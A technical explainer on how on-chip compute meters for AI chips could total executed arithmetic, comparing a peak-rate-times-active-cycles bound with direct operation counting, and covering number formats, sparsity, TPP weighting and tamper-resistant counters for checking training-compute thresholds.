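# Metering AI chips by peak throughput times active time or by counting executed operations

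## Why AI chips would meter arithmetic, and the two ways to do it

A compute meter is a circuit in an AI chip that keeps a running total of the arithmetic the chip has done. The idea comes from AI regulation, where several laws and draft treaties classify models by how much computation went into training them. Outsiders who want to check that amount mostly have to rely on the developer's own figure. A meter would give them a reading from the chip to use instead.

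The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single multiplication or addition of numbers stored in floating-point, the usual computer format for numbers with a fractional part. FLOP is a quantity and FLOP/s is a rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the quantity to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the rate its speed. The meter could either multiply the time the chip's matrix-multiplying units were busy by their maximum rate, or count the operations as they happen.

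### Thresholds in FLOP

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes any such model with high-impact capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The article also requires the Commission to amend this figure when technical progress makes that necessary.

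California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", as quoted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a draft treaty from November 2025, proposes far lower limits. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and the ban would need approval and monitoring. The lowest threshold is a thousand times below the EU's. Sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would reach 10^22 in roughly a week and 10^24 in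 two years.

Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation goes into training it, but no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training, so they use computation as a proxy. A recital of the AI Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls cumulative training computation "one of the relevant approximations". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that training compute correlates with performance, that a developer can estimate it before a run starts, and that others can in principle verify it afterwards. The paper adds that very large amounts cost so much that a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies.

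Training compute is still an imperfect proxy for capability. The same article cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. The article therefore recommends using the threshold to flag models for a closer look. There is also no agreed standard for which operations belong in the total, and a perfect meter wouldn't settle that. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic data.

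### Who supplies the number today

Companies currently calculate their own figures. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, and must include the information that demonstrates this. The trade publication PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification contains the provider's estimate of the compute and its method of calculation. The Commission can designate a model without being notified, but it has to find out about the model first. California also leaves developers to judge whether they are over the threshold. But its legislature requires the state's Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the definitions, to consider whether parties other than the developer could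 verify them.

Self-reported figures can be wrong even when nobody lies. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on 288 chips at NVIDIA. The job's software calculated that it was using 54.27% of the chips' maximum rate, but hardware counters measured 25.58%, because the software's formula did not fit the model's unusual architecture. Overstating the work is less worrying for a regulator than understating it, but the figure was off by a factor of two even at the company that designs the chips.

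Rival states would want something better than each other's estimates. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds some form of compute usage reporting in five and on-chip verification mechanisms in four. Inspectors could also estimate operations from outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one method, which is to measure the electricity the chips use and multiply it by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. That number varies with temperature, cooling, wear and the workload. With a meter beside the arithmetic units, inspectors would not have to infer operations from electricity use.

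### The hardware, and one small multiplication

An NVIDIA chip does its arithmetic in repeated blocks called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. An H100 has 132. Each SM contains tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of matrices (other makers call theirs matrix units), and ordinary arithmetic units for everything else. A clock keeps the parts in step, and each tick is a clock cycle. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the tensor cores of one H100 SM can do 4,096 FLOP per cycle on 16-bit numbers, while the ordinary units can do 256 on 32-bit numbers. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in training a model and in running a finished one (inference), so a meter on the tensor cores alone would cover nearly all the arithmetic in a typical AI workload.

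Multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices takes 4,194,304 operations. The result has 128 × 128 entries, and each entry is the sum of 128 products, so it needs 128 multiplications and 128 additions (with the first product added to zero). In general, multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes 2MNK operations, because each of the M × N entries needs K multiplications and K additions. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* derives the rule in the same way. One SM at full speed would finish the 128-by-128 example in 1,024 cycles, or a little over half a microsecond.

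A chip's full speed depends on the format it uses to store numbers. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits per number, and FP8 uses 8. Shorter formats usually run faster, and an H100 runs twice as fast with 8 bits as with 16. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether a low-precision operation should count as much as a high-precision one. The draft treaty uses the raw number of operations or the FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher. If equivalence is based on bit length, an 8-bit operation would still count as one and a 32-bit operation as two.

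Rated peak throughput is the most operations per second that the chip can perform in a given number format. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* calculates it as the operations per cycle in one SM times the number of SMs times the clock rate. For an H100 in FP16, that is 4,096 × 132 × about 1.83 billion cycles per second, or the 989 trillion FLOP/s that Scher and colleagues use as their yardstick for a chip.

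Real workloads run well below this because the tensor cores spend much of their time waiting for data. If the SM in the example takes 2,560 cycles to do work that could have taken 1,024, its utilization is 40%. For a whole training job, the usual measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU), the operations per second that the model's mathematics requires, as a share of rated peak. Pedersen and colleagues give 35–50% as the healthy range and report that a group of NVIDIA's own clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks. Multiplying peak throughput by elapsed hours for those clusters would overstate the required arithmetic about fivefold, so the simpler of the two meter designs leaves out idle time.

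### What makes a meter secure

AI chips already have performance counters, which record things like memory accesses and floating-point operations so that programmers can find bugs and speed up their code. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the user can directly control and reset these counters. That helps with debugging, but it means regulators can't rely on the counters when a user wants to hide something.

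A secure meter is a counter that the user cannot tamper with. Nobody can reset it except when the rules allow, such as when a licence is renewed, and a verifier can confirm that a reading came from a particular chip. To make this possible, the chip generates a pair of cryptographic keys and digitally signs each reading with the private key, which never leaves the chip. The verifier, who receives the public key in advance, uses it to check the signature. A forged or altered reading fails the check.

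The total also has to survive a power cut, or the user could erase it by unplugging the chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the chip is off. Permanent memory is too slow for a total that grows by trillions every second, and constant rewriting would wear it out. So they propose that the chip hold the running total in fast memory and copy it to permanent memory at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a small store of charge to power a final copy if the electricity fails.

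This leaves open what the meter should measure. O'Gara and colleagues think a secure meter should be able to record quantities including "tensor core usage" and "arithmetic operation count", and the two designs start from these two quantities.

### The two designs

The activity design counts active cycles, the clock cycles in which the tensor cores are busy, and multiplies that count by the most operations the cores can do in one cycle. The product is the activity bound. Suppose the tensor cores in the example register as busy in 1,280 of the 2,560 cycles but run below their full rate in some of them. The activity bound is then 1,280 × 4,096 = 5,242,880 FLOP, although the cores executed only 4,194,304. The bound divided by the executed count, here 1.25, is the overcount factor. The bound can be too high but never too low, provided the meter catches every busy cycle and uses a peak rate no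 lower than the true one.

The counting design adds up the operations that the hardware executes. In the example, it would count 4,194,304 operations, however long the SM took. The count can still exceed the number of operations the multiplication needs. If the first matrix had only 100 rows, the multiplication would need 3,276,800 operations. But software commonly divides matrices into fixed-size blocks and fills the empty part of a block with zeros, so with 128-row blocks the chip would still execute all 4,194,304 operations, and the counter would include them. The counter also counts work again when the chip repeats it, for instance after a crash.

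The counting design would be more accurate, but the hardware also has to be simple, because someone must add the circuit to a commercial chip and then convince suspicious outsiders that it does what its makers promise. The meter must also resist undercounting, since a developer with something to hide would look for work that the chip performs and the meter misses. Overestimates can harm people who have done nothing wrong. A research group whose code uses the chip inefficiently could get a reading that looks like a much larger job and face paperwork, an inspection or a refused permit.

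### Quantity, not purpose

The thresholds apply to training, but neither meter can distinguish training from other work. A matrix multiplication is the same operation whether it is used to update a model's parameters, answer a customer's question or simulate the weather. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat compute accounting, which produces signed measurements of computational activity, as a separate task from workload classification, which tries to establish what kind of work the chips did. Scher and colleagues also make distinguishing training from inference a separate step in monitoring, and they would at first rely on inspectors with physical access to the chips.

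A verifier also can't tell from a chip's meter reading which run the arithmetic belonged to. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would keep 10,000 H100s busy for about a month at 40% utilization, so the verifier would have to add up thousands of readings and use other evidence to establish which chips took part.

Still, if all the chips at a site together report less than the limit, and the meters don't undercount, then no training run above the limit took place on those chips. A high total is much harder to interpret, because inference over a popular model's lifetime can use several orders of magnitude more computation than training did, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes. A company could pass 10^25 operations on its meters just by answering users' questions.

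## How peak rate times active time bounds the arithmetic done

The activity bound works because an SM's tensor cores can do only a limited number of operations per clock cycle, and none when they are idle.

### The derivation

Let p be the most operations that one SM's tensor cores can do in a cycle. Let a_i be the active cycles of SM number i over some period, and E_i the operations it executes in that period. Then for every SM

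E_i ≤ p × a_i

and for the chip as a whole

E = sum(E_i) ≤ p × sum(a_i).

The second line holds for any clock speed, program or matrix shape. Inefficient software only widens the gap between the two sides, because the tensor cores spend more of their active cycles working below p.

A counter can miss active cycles because a tensor instruction can last longer than one cycle. On the V100, an NVIDIA chip from 2017, one instruction multiplies a pair of 16-by-16 blocks. Pedersen and colleagues put this at 8,192 FLOP. An SM on that chip can do 1,024 FLOP per cycle, so the instruction takes at least eight cycles. If the counter counted only the cycle in which an instruction started, the bound would be an eighth of the arithmetic done.

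So the busy signal has to stay on for as long as an instruction occupies the tensor cores. The existing tensor counter seems to work this way. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, which documents the performance counters in its monitoring software, says that a reading of 100% corresponds to one tensor instruction every other cycle, so the counter must include the cycles in between.

The bound leaves out the ordinary arithmetic units, but Pedersen and colleagues cite a finding that matrix multiplications account for 99.8% of the operations in a layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A user could move matrix arithmetic to the ordinary units to avoid being metered, but the job would run much more slowly. According to NVIDIA's preliminary 2022 figures for the H100, the ordinary units have about an eighth of the tensor cores' speed in 16-bit formats.

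### Rebuilding the rated peak

For an H100 working in a 16-bit format, p is 4,096, so its 132 SMs can do 540,672 FLOP per cycle. At the tensor cores' maximum clock rate of 1,830 MHz, this gives the rated peak of 989.4 trillion FLOP/s. In an hour at that rate, the chip would do 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to compute accounting, describes this as the most the chip could do in that time. Sixteen H100s running at the rated peak would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. This matches the draft treaty's estimate of roughly a week, but real training would take longer because chips don't run at peak the whole time.

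The clock rate in this calculation is easy to get wrong. Pedersen and colleagues point out that an H100's tensor cores run at no more than 1,830 MHz in the shorter formats, while the rest of the SM can reach 1,980 MHz. An outsider who estimated p from the specification by dividing 989.4 TFLOP/s by 132 SMs and 1,980 MHz would get about 3,786 FLOP per cycle, 8% below the true figure. A meter using that value would undercount a well-tuned job, whereas too high a value would only loosen the bound.

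Published figures give a decent check on p for older chips. The forum thread *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?* divides the rated 312 TFLOP/s of NVIDIA's A100 by its 108 SMs and by 2,048 FLOP per SM per cycle to get 1,410 MHz, in line with the chip's published maximum clock. The check is weaker for the newer GB200, because Pedersen and colleagues found no published clock rate for its tensor cores. They used the SM clock rate of 2,062 MHz instead. Multiplying that by 148 SMs and 8,192 FLOP per SM per cycle gives 2,500 TFLOP/s, which matches the specification. Still, an inspector would do better to get p from the circuit design than from a specification sheet.

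The product name doesn't identify the peak either. These calculations use the SXM5 version of the H100, but NVIDIA also describes a plug-in card version with 114 SMs. A meter that multiplies seconds by the whole chip's rated peak needs the right figure for each version. One that instead adds up active cycles across all SMs needs only p.

### What counts as active

"Active" can mean several things, and the choice makes a large difference to the reading.

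The loosest meaning of "active" is that a program is running. NVIDIA's monitoring software has a counter close to this, which counts time when a program has control of the chip and any part of the compute hardware is busy. Another counter treats an SM as active when it has at least one warp (a group of 32 threads) to run. But the warp may be waiting for data from memory, so even this counter can read 100% while the tensor cores are idle.

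A meter could instead monitor only the tensor cores. The simpler way is to combine the busy signals from all the SMs into one, so that a cycle counts as active if any tensor core on the chip is busy. The combined signal doesn't show how many SMs are working, so the meter has to multiply each active cycle by the chip's full 540,672 FLOP. The more precise way is to count each SM's busy cycles separately and add them up, as in the derivation above.

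To compare them, take an H100 that runs a program for one second at a steady 1,352 MHz. The same 66 of its 132 SMs use their tensor cores in the same half of the cycles, and the other 66 do no tensor work. While active, the tensor cores run at 80% of their peak. Each of the 66 SMs then has 676 million active cycles, and the chip executes

66 × 676,000,000 × 4,096 × 0.8 = about 146 trillion FLOP.

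The three meanings of "active" give these readings:

| What counts as active | Calculation | Reading, in trillion FLOP | Overcount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program is running | 1 second × rated peak | 989 | 6.8 |
| Any tensor core is busy | 676 million cycles × 132 SMs × 4,096 | 365 | 2.5 |
| Each SM's busy cycles, added up | 676 million cycles × 66 SMs × 4,096 | 183 | 1.25 |

All three are valid upper bounds. The overcount of 6.8 in the first row is the product of four factors. The clock ran below its maximum (a factor of 1.35), the tensor cores were idle in half the cycles (2), half the SMs did no tensor work (2), and the busy SMs ran at 80% of peak (1.25). Counting cycles in which any core is busy removes the first two factors. Counting per SM also removes the third. The fourth remains under any version of the activity design, because a busy signal is either on or off.

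Another weakness of the middle design is that its reading depends on when the SMs are active. Suppose 33 of the 66 SMs did their work in the first half of the second and the other 33 in the second half. The chip would execute the same 146 trillion FLOP, and the per-SM reading would still be 183 trillion. But some tensor core would be busy in every cycle, so the middle design's reading would double to 731 trillion. In the extreme case, with one SM working at a time, this design would overstate the arithmetic 132-fold even if that SM ran at full speed.

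Small matrices can also leave many SMs idle. Software divides the result of a multiplication into blocks called tiles and assigns them to the SMs. Pedersen and colleagues give 128 by 256 as a typical tile size for 8-bit work. A 1,024-by-1,024 result contains 32 tiles of that size, enough to occupy 32 of the 132 SMs, so the middle design would overstate the work at least fourfold. The overstatement would vary in practice because software can choose smaller tiles to use more SMs.

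NVIDIA's existing tensor counter is closest to the per-SM design, although it reports an average instead of a sum. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a reading of 20% can mean either that a fifth of the SMs were busy the whole time or that all of them were busy for a fifth of the time. This ambiguity makes it harder for a programmer to find a bottleneck, but it doesn't affect the bound, because the total of active SM cycles is the same in both cases.

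A designer could also meter each tensor core separately. An H100 has four in every SM, 528 in all. If only one of an SM's four tensor cores were busy during a cycle, a per-core meter would add 1,024 FLOP instead of the 4,096 that a per-SM meter would add. This would require four times as many counters.

Newer chips make it less obvious where to attach the counter. A reply in the forum thread *What is the different between "SM: Pipe Tc Cycles Active" and "SM: Pipe Tensor Cycles ..."* explains that a separate control unit issues some tensor instructions in the latest NVIDIA designs. This unit has its own active-cycle counter, and one instruction can run on two neighbouring SMs. In such cases, a meter attached to the control unit would have to include both SMs, or it would undercount the work by half.

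### Counting cycles instead of seconds

A chip constantly adjusts its clock rate to manage its power use and temperature. Pedersen and colleagues ran a large 16-bit matrix multiplication continuously on an H100 and sampled the clock a thousand times a second. The clock rate ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz, with a mean of 1,352 MHz, and stayed well below the 1,830 MHz used to calculate the rated peak.

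A meter that measures active time in seconds has to multiply it by a rate per second, which depends on the clock. One option is to always use the rated peak. In the example, the 66 busy SMs were each active for half a second, which gives 247 trillion FLOP at rated peak, compared with 183 trillion from counting cycles. The extra 35% comes entirely from assuming a faster clock than the chip had. This method is safe only if the chip can never run above its rated clock. If someone found a way to run it faster, it could exceed the rated peak and the meter would undercount.

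The other option is to use the measured clock rate. But NVIDIA's clock reading gives the rate at a single instant, while its tensor activity reading is an average over an interval. If the clock were at 1,201 MHz at that instant, the computed bound in the example would fall to 162 trillion FLOP. That is still above the 146 trillion executed, but only because the tensor cores were running at 80% of peak. If they had been running above about 89% of peak, the bound would have been lower than the amount executed.

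The errors mostly cancel out over many snapshots. Pedersen and colleagues recorded a GB200 for 3,000 seconds and compared utilization calculated from one snapshot per second with utilization calculated from one every 30 seconds. The 95% range of the error stayed within 0.22 percentage points. That is easily accurate enough to find inefficient jobs, which was their goal. But a meter for verification has to produce a valid bound even for a short job, or one whose owner is trying to keep the reading low.

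Counting active cycles avoids both problems. The tensor cores can do at most p operations in a cycle, however long the cycle lasts. The count grows faster or slower with the clock, so nobody has to know the clock rate.

The counter must run on the tensor cores' clock. On an H100, a counter driven by the SM's 1,980 MHz clock while the tensor cores ran at 1,830 MHz would overcount cycles by about 8%. A counter on a slower clock than the tensor cores would miss cycles, so peak rate times active time would no longer be a guaranteed upper bound on the arithmetic done.

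Existing hardware comes close to this. The tensor activity counter counts active cycles and total cycles but reports only their ratio. A ratio of 50% could correspond to any number of cycles, which is why Pedersen and colleagues have to multiply it by the clock rate to estimate throughput. A secure meter could keep the running total of active cycles instead.

Multiplying peak throughput by the fraction of time the tensor cores are active can overstate the arithmetic done, as an example in NVIDIA's documentation shows. A test program on an A100 keeps tensor activity at about 93% and achieves close to 253 TFLOP/s. Multiplying 93% by the rated peak of 312 TFLOP/s gives 290, about 15% too much. If the tensor cores worked at full rate whenever they were active, the clock must have averaged about 1,230 MHz instead of the 1,410 MHz used for the rated peak. The cores may also have worked below full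 rate, but the example doesn't include the clock speed, so we can't tell.

### Which number format to assume

So far p has been the 16-bit figure. For 8-bit numbers on an H100, p is 8,192, which raises the rated peak to 1,978 TFLOP/s. The tensor activity counter records a busy cycle the same way for every format, so a meter that relies on such a counter can guarantee an upper bound only if its designers set p to the value for the fastest format the chip supports.

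Setting p to the FP8 peak rate doubles the reading for 16-bit work on an H100. The per-SM figure in the example rises from 183 to 365 trillion FLOP, which is also the result of using the 16-bit value of p and counting cycles in which any tensor core is busy. The FP8 value also covers 8-bit integer work, which H100 tensor cores do at the same rate. This matters under California's law because its threshold includes integer operations.

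The overstatement is far larger for scientific computing, which often needs 64-bit numbers. NVIDIA's preliminary peak rates for the H100's tensor cores are 60 TFLOP/s in 64-bit and 2,000 TFLOP/s in FP8. Using the FP8 rate would overstate the arithmetic in a 64-bit simulation at least 33-fold.

Newer chips widen the gap, because their designers have concentrated on speeding up the short formats. A GB200 supports a 4-bit format called NVFP4, with a peak four times that of BF16. The specifications that NVIDIA gives for its Rubin chip put the ratio at 8.75:

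| Chip | 16-bit peak, TFLOP/s | Fastest peak, TFLOP/s | Overstatement of 16-bit work |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,978 (8-bit) | 2 times |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 10,000 (4-bit) | 4 times |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 8.75 times |

For the bound to be guaranteed, p has to be the theoretical maximum, even though measured speeds are lower. In tests on large matrices, Pedersen and colleagues found that a GB200 was 6.10 times as fast in NVFP4 as in TF32, a slower format, while the theoretical ratio is 8. Part of the shortfall comes from extra scaling factors that the chip has to process along with the 4-bit numbers. But better software could close some of the gap, and a meter that used the measured ratio would then undercount.

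### Separate counters for each format

The way to avoid overstating 16-bit work is to keep a separate count of active cycles for each format. If a_i is now the number of active SM cycles in format i, and p_i is the most operations an SM can do per cycle in that format, the bound becomes

sum(p_i × a_i).

In the example, the 16-bit counter would count all the active cycles, and the reading would return to 183 trillion FLOP. If tensor cores in the same SM worked in two formats during the same cycle, both counters could count that cycle. The reading would then be somewhat high, but it would still be an upper bound.

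The chip already has the necessary information about number formats, because the hardware must process each format differently. NVIDIA's monitoring software reports activity separately for the ordinary 16-, 32- and 64-bit units, but it uses a single tensor counter for both floating-point and integer instructions. Pedersen and colleagues also read operation counts for a particular format with Nsight Compute, a tool for analysing individual programs.

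These counters would record the format the hardware used, which may differ from the one the programmer chose. For example, Pedersen and colleagues found that NVIDIA's matrix library sometimes sends TF32 work to the 16-bit hardware. The bound still holds because it uses the peak rate of the hardware that did the work.

Another approach is to use a single peak adjusted for the mix of formats. Pedersen and colleagues do this when they calculate the utilization of a job that uses several formats. Their effective peak is

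P_eff = sum(F_i) / sum(F_i / P_i)

where F_i is the number of operations the job executes in format i, and P_i is the chip's rated peak in that format. Each F_i / P_i is the shortest time in which the chip could do that part of the work, so the formula divides the total number of operations by the shortest total time. If an H100 does half its operations in FP8 and half in BF16, the effective peak is 1,319 TFLOP/s. This is lower than the simple average of the two peaks, 1,484 TFLOP/s, because the BF16 half takes twice as long as the FP8 half.

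Multiplying this effective peak by the active time also gives an upper bound on the number of operations executed, sum(F_i). The active time is at least sum(F_i / P_i), so the product is at least sum(F_i).

The formula requires the split of operations between formats. A developer could report this split, but then the bound would depend on the developer's honesty. If a developer trained in FP8 and declared the whole job as BF16, the calculated bound would be half what it should be. Separate counters for each format measure the split on the chip itself.

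During a month of training on 6,144 GB200 chips at NVIDIA, the job normally mixed NVFP4, FP8 and BF16, but the team switched to BF16 alone for several debugging periods. Pedersen and colleagues saw utilization rise in those periods while each chip's throughput stayed roughly constant, because the same number of operations takes more cycles in BF16. A meter with a single counter for all formats would have recorded more arithmetic, even though the chips were doing about the same amount.

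### Sparsity

Matrices in AI models often contain many zeros, and multiplying by zero is wasted effort. Recent NVIDIA tensor cores have a feature called structured sparsity, which skips these multiplications when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, such as two in every group of four values. This doubles the tensor cores' speed on an H100. Dense operations don't use the feature.

NVIDIA's preliminary H100 specifications list two 16-bit peaks, 1,000 TFLOP/s and 2,000 TFLOP/s. The higher one, which they describe as "effective", includes operations that the chip skips. Each streaming multiprocessor still executes at most 4,096 FLOP per cycle, so the lower (dense) peak is enough for an upper bound on executed operations.

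The activity bound can be lower than the operation count of the original multiplication if the chip skips zeros. The 128-by-128 example takes 4,194,304 operations by the usual formula. If half of one matrix is zeros in the right pattern, an SM could finish in 512 cycles instead of 1,024, and the activity bound would be 2,097,152 FLOP, half the formula's count. Regulators would have to decide whether the skipped operations count towards a training total. If they do, the meter needs either a doubled value of p or another counter for sparse cycles. A meter with one counter for everything would have to use four times the dense 16-bit value on an H100. Its reading in the earlier example would be 731 trillion FLOP.

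Advertised figures can mislead anyone who doesn't check which peak they refer to. In the same document, NVIDIA says a group of eight H100s delivers over 32 petaFLOPS, or about 4,000 TFLOP/s per chip. The figure is that high because it is the peak for sparse FP8 operations.

Doubling the dense figure doesn't work for every chip either. Rubin's listed peak is 50,000 TFLOP/s for NVFP4 inference and 35,000 for NVFP4 training. According to the footnotes, the first figure is sparse and the second dense, so sparsity adds only about 43%. A regulator would need a table of peaks for every chip model that states each entry's number format and whether it is sparse or dense.

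The choice of peak can greatly change how soon a large site's reading passes a legal threshold. NVIDIA describes a data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips. If all of them were constantly active, their combined reading would pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold after 83 minutes if the meter used the sparse 4-bit peak, and after more than 17 hours if it used the 16-bit peak.

### Weighting operations by length

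US export controls already have a way of comparing chips that use different number formats. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an amendment to the rules on which chips need an export licence. The measure is called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

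MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate computations per second. The 2 is there because each computation counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Some research papers count the pair as one operation. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* describes this as the most common reason papers disagree by a factor of two. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication.

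One of the thresholds in the rule is a TPP of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The rule uses dense figures and takes the peak from the manufacturer's published claims. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still uses the measure, and made a TPP below 21,000 one of the conditions for reviewing certain exports to China case by case.

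TPP describes how fast a chip could work and doesn't measure how much work it has done, but a meter could apply the same bit-length weighting to active cycles. In one cycle, an H100's SM can do 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers or 8,192 on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying by the bit length gives 65,536 either way. The meter could therefore add the same amount for each active cycle without recording which of the two formats the chip was using. Dividing the total by 16 would convert it to 16-bit-equivalent operations. On a GB200, the 4-bit and 16-bit formats also give equal products.

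Rubin is an exception, with a TPP of 64,000 from 16-bit operations and 140,000 from either 8-bit or 4-bit ones. A weighted meter with one counter would have to use the higher figure, so it would overstate 16-bit work by a factor of 2.2, which is still much less than the factor of 8.75 for unweighted operations. Weighting would also reduce the overstatement of 64-bit scientific work on an H100 from 33-fold to about fourfold.

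A weighted reading can't simply replace a raw one, however. In the running example, the weighted reading would be 183 trillion 16-bit-equivalent operations, but the raw count could have been as high as 365 trillion if the chip had been working in FP8. The EU's threshold isn't weighted, so an 8-bit training run could exceed 10^25 raw operations while its weighted reading stayed below that number. The draft treaty avoids this by using whichever figure is higher. If a law used only the weighted figure, developers could do twice as many operations under the same limit by moving from 16 bits to 8, and four times as many by moving to 4.

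## How a meter would count executed operations

A counting meter works because a matrix instruction multiplies blocks of a set size, and the size determines the number of operations.

### From instructions to operations

Whenever the chip runs a matrix instruction, the meter detects it, reads its block size and number format, finds the number of operations it performs and adds that number to a running total. If the chip executes n_k instructions of type k, and each of them performs w_k operations, the total is

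E = sum(w_k × n_k).

The number w_k is the instruction's weight. An instruction that multiplies an M-by-K block by a K-by-N block has a weight of 2MNK FLOP, by the same rule as for whole matrices. Engineers write the block size as M×N×K. A 16×16×16 instruction performs 2 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 8,192 FLOP, and a 16×8×16 instruction performs 4,096 because it produces half as many columns. The 128-by-128 multiplication needs 512 of the larger instructions or 1,024 of the smaller ones, and the total is 4,194,304 FLOP either way.

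Programmers already use this procedure to tune their software. In *Hierarchical Roofline Performance Analysis for Deep Learning Applications*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied a climate-imaging program on V100s by counting the tensor instructions and multiplying by 512. Pedersen and colleagues give 8,192 FLOP per instruction on the same chip, which is 16 times as much. The two figures are consistent because 8,192 FLOP is the work in one 16×16×16 multiplication as a programmer writes it, which the V100 carries out as 16 smaller machine instructions. *Modeling Deep Learning Accelerator Enabled GPUs* (2018) breaks the same multiplication down further, into 64 operations on 4-by-4 blocks, each worth 128 FLOP. A meter would overstate the work 16-fold if it counted machine instructions but used the programmer's weight, and understate it 16-fold if it made the reverse mistake.

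On several generations of NVIDIA chips, the name of the machine instruction contains the block size. *MPGemmFI* (2023), a study of hardware faults in matrix multiplication, explains that "16816" in an instruction name on the A100's generation stands for 16×8×16, and "1688" for 16×8×8. The H100's generation, called Hopper, added much larger instructions, which *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024) lists. The rule gives these weights:

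| Machine instruction | Chip generation | Input format | Block size | Weight, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMA.1688 | A100 | TF32 | 16×8×8 | 2,048 |
| HMMA.16816 | A100 | FP16 or BF16 | 16×8×16 | 4,096 |
| HGMMA.64x256x16 | H100 | FP16 | 64×256×16 | 524,288 |
| QGMMA.64x256x32 | H100 | FP8 | 64×256×32 | 1,048,576 |

The third weight can be checked against instruction timing. Each SM in an H100 does at most 4,096 FP16 FLOP per cycle, so 524,288 FLOP should take at least 128 cycles. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) measured a latency of 128 cycles for dense instructions of this type.

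However, an instruction's listed size can understate how many operations it performs. A table from AMD, which also makes AI chips, includes a 16-bit instruction with a size of 4×4×4. The instruction performs 2,048 FLOP, rather than the 128 its size suggests, because it multiplies 16 pairs of blocks at once.

On Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200, the meter would have to read both the instruction's name and the 32-bit descriptor that comes with it. LLVM's *[NVVM][NVPTX] Add support for tcgen05.mma (PR #151949)* (2025), a code contribution to an open-source compiler project, shows that this descriptor contains the shapes and types of the matrices. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Number of floating point operations in one HMMA instruction*, that number differs by variant and by architecture, so someone would have to draw up and check a new set of weights for every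 chip generation.

The counter must also be large enough to hold the running total. At an H100's rated peak, a 64-bit counter that increased by one for each FLOP would overflow after a little over five hours and start again from zero. Counting in units of 512 FLOP would extend this to about 110 days. AMD's chips use that unit, and the count stays exact for the instructions in AMD's table because each performs a multiple of 512 FLOP.

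### Existing operation counters

AMD's *MI300 and MI200 Series performance counters and metrics* lists separate counters for matrix operations in FP16, BF16, FP32, FP64 and 8-bit integers. A 16×16×16 instruction in FP16 would raise the FP16 counter by 16 units. The manual also lists a counter for the cycles the matrix unit is busy, so these chips already collect the raw data for both meter designs.

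NVIDIA's equivalents are available through Nsight Compute, and the forum thread *Tensor Core Flops* lists them. Each input format has its own counter, sometimes split further by result format, and most counters have separate versions for sparse and dense operations. The user who started the thread couldn't find any of these counters because they had a slightly older version of the tool.

Programmers use these counters to study one program at a time, often by running it repeatedly. Yang and colleagues collected one measurement per run to limit the slowdown, and had to configure the software to make the same choices every time. A secure meter would have to record everything in a single run.

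### What counts as one operation

An exact count still depends on a definition of an operation, and engineers use several.

The 2MNK rule counts a fused multiply-add (a × b + c in a single step) as two operations, but *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (2022) counts it as one, so its total for a 16×8×16 instruction is 2,048 operations instead of 4,096. Either convention works if the peak rate uses the same one. An earlier draft of *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) mixed the two, dividing some counts based on one operation per multiply-add by peak rates based on two, until an independent review caught the mistake.

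NVIDIA once offered a tool that let users choose the weights used in counting operations. NVIDIA's *Achieved FLOPs* warns that the theoretical peak is a valid upper limit only with the default weights. A secure meter must not let the user change the weights.

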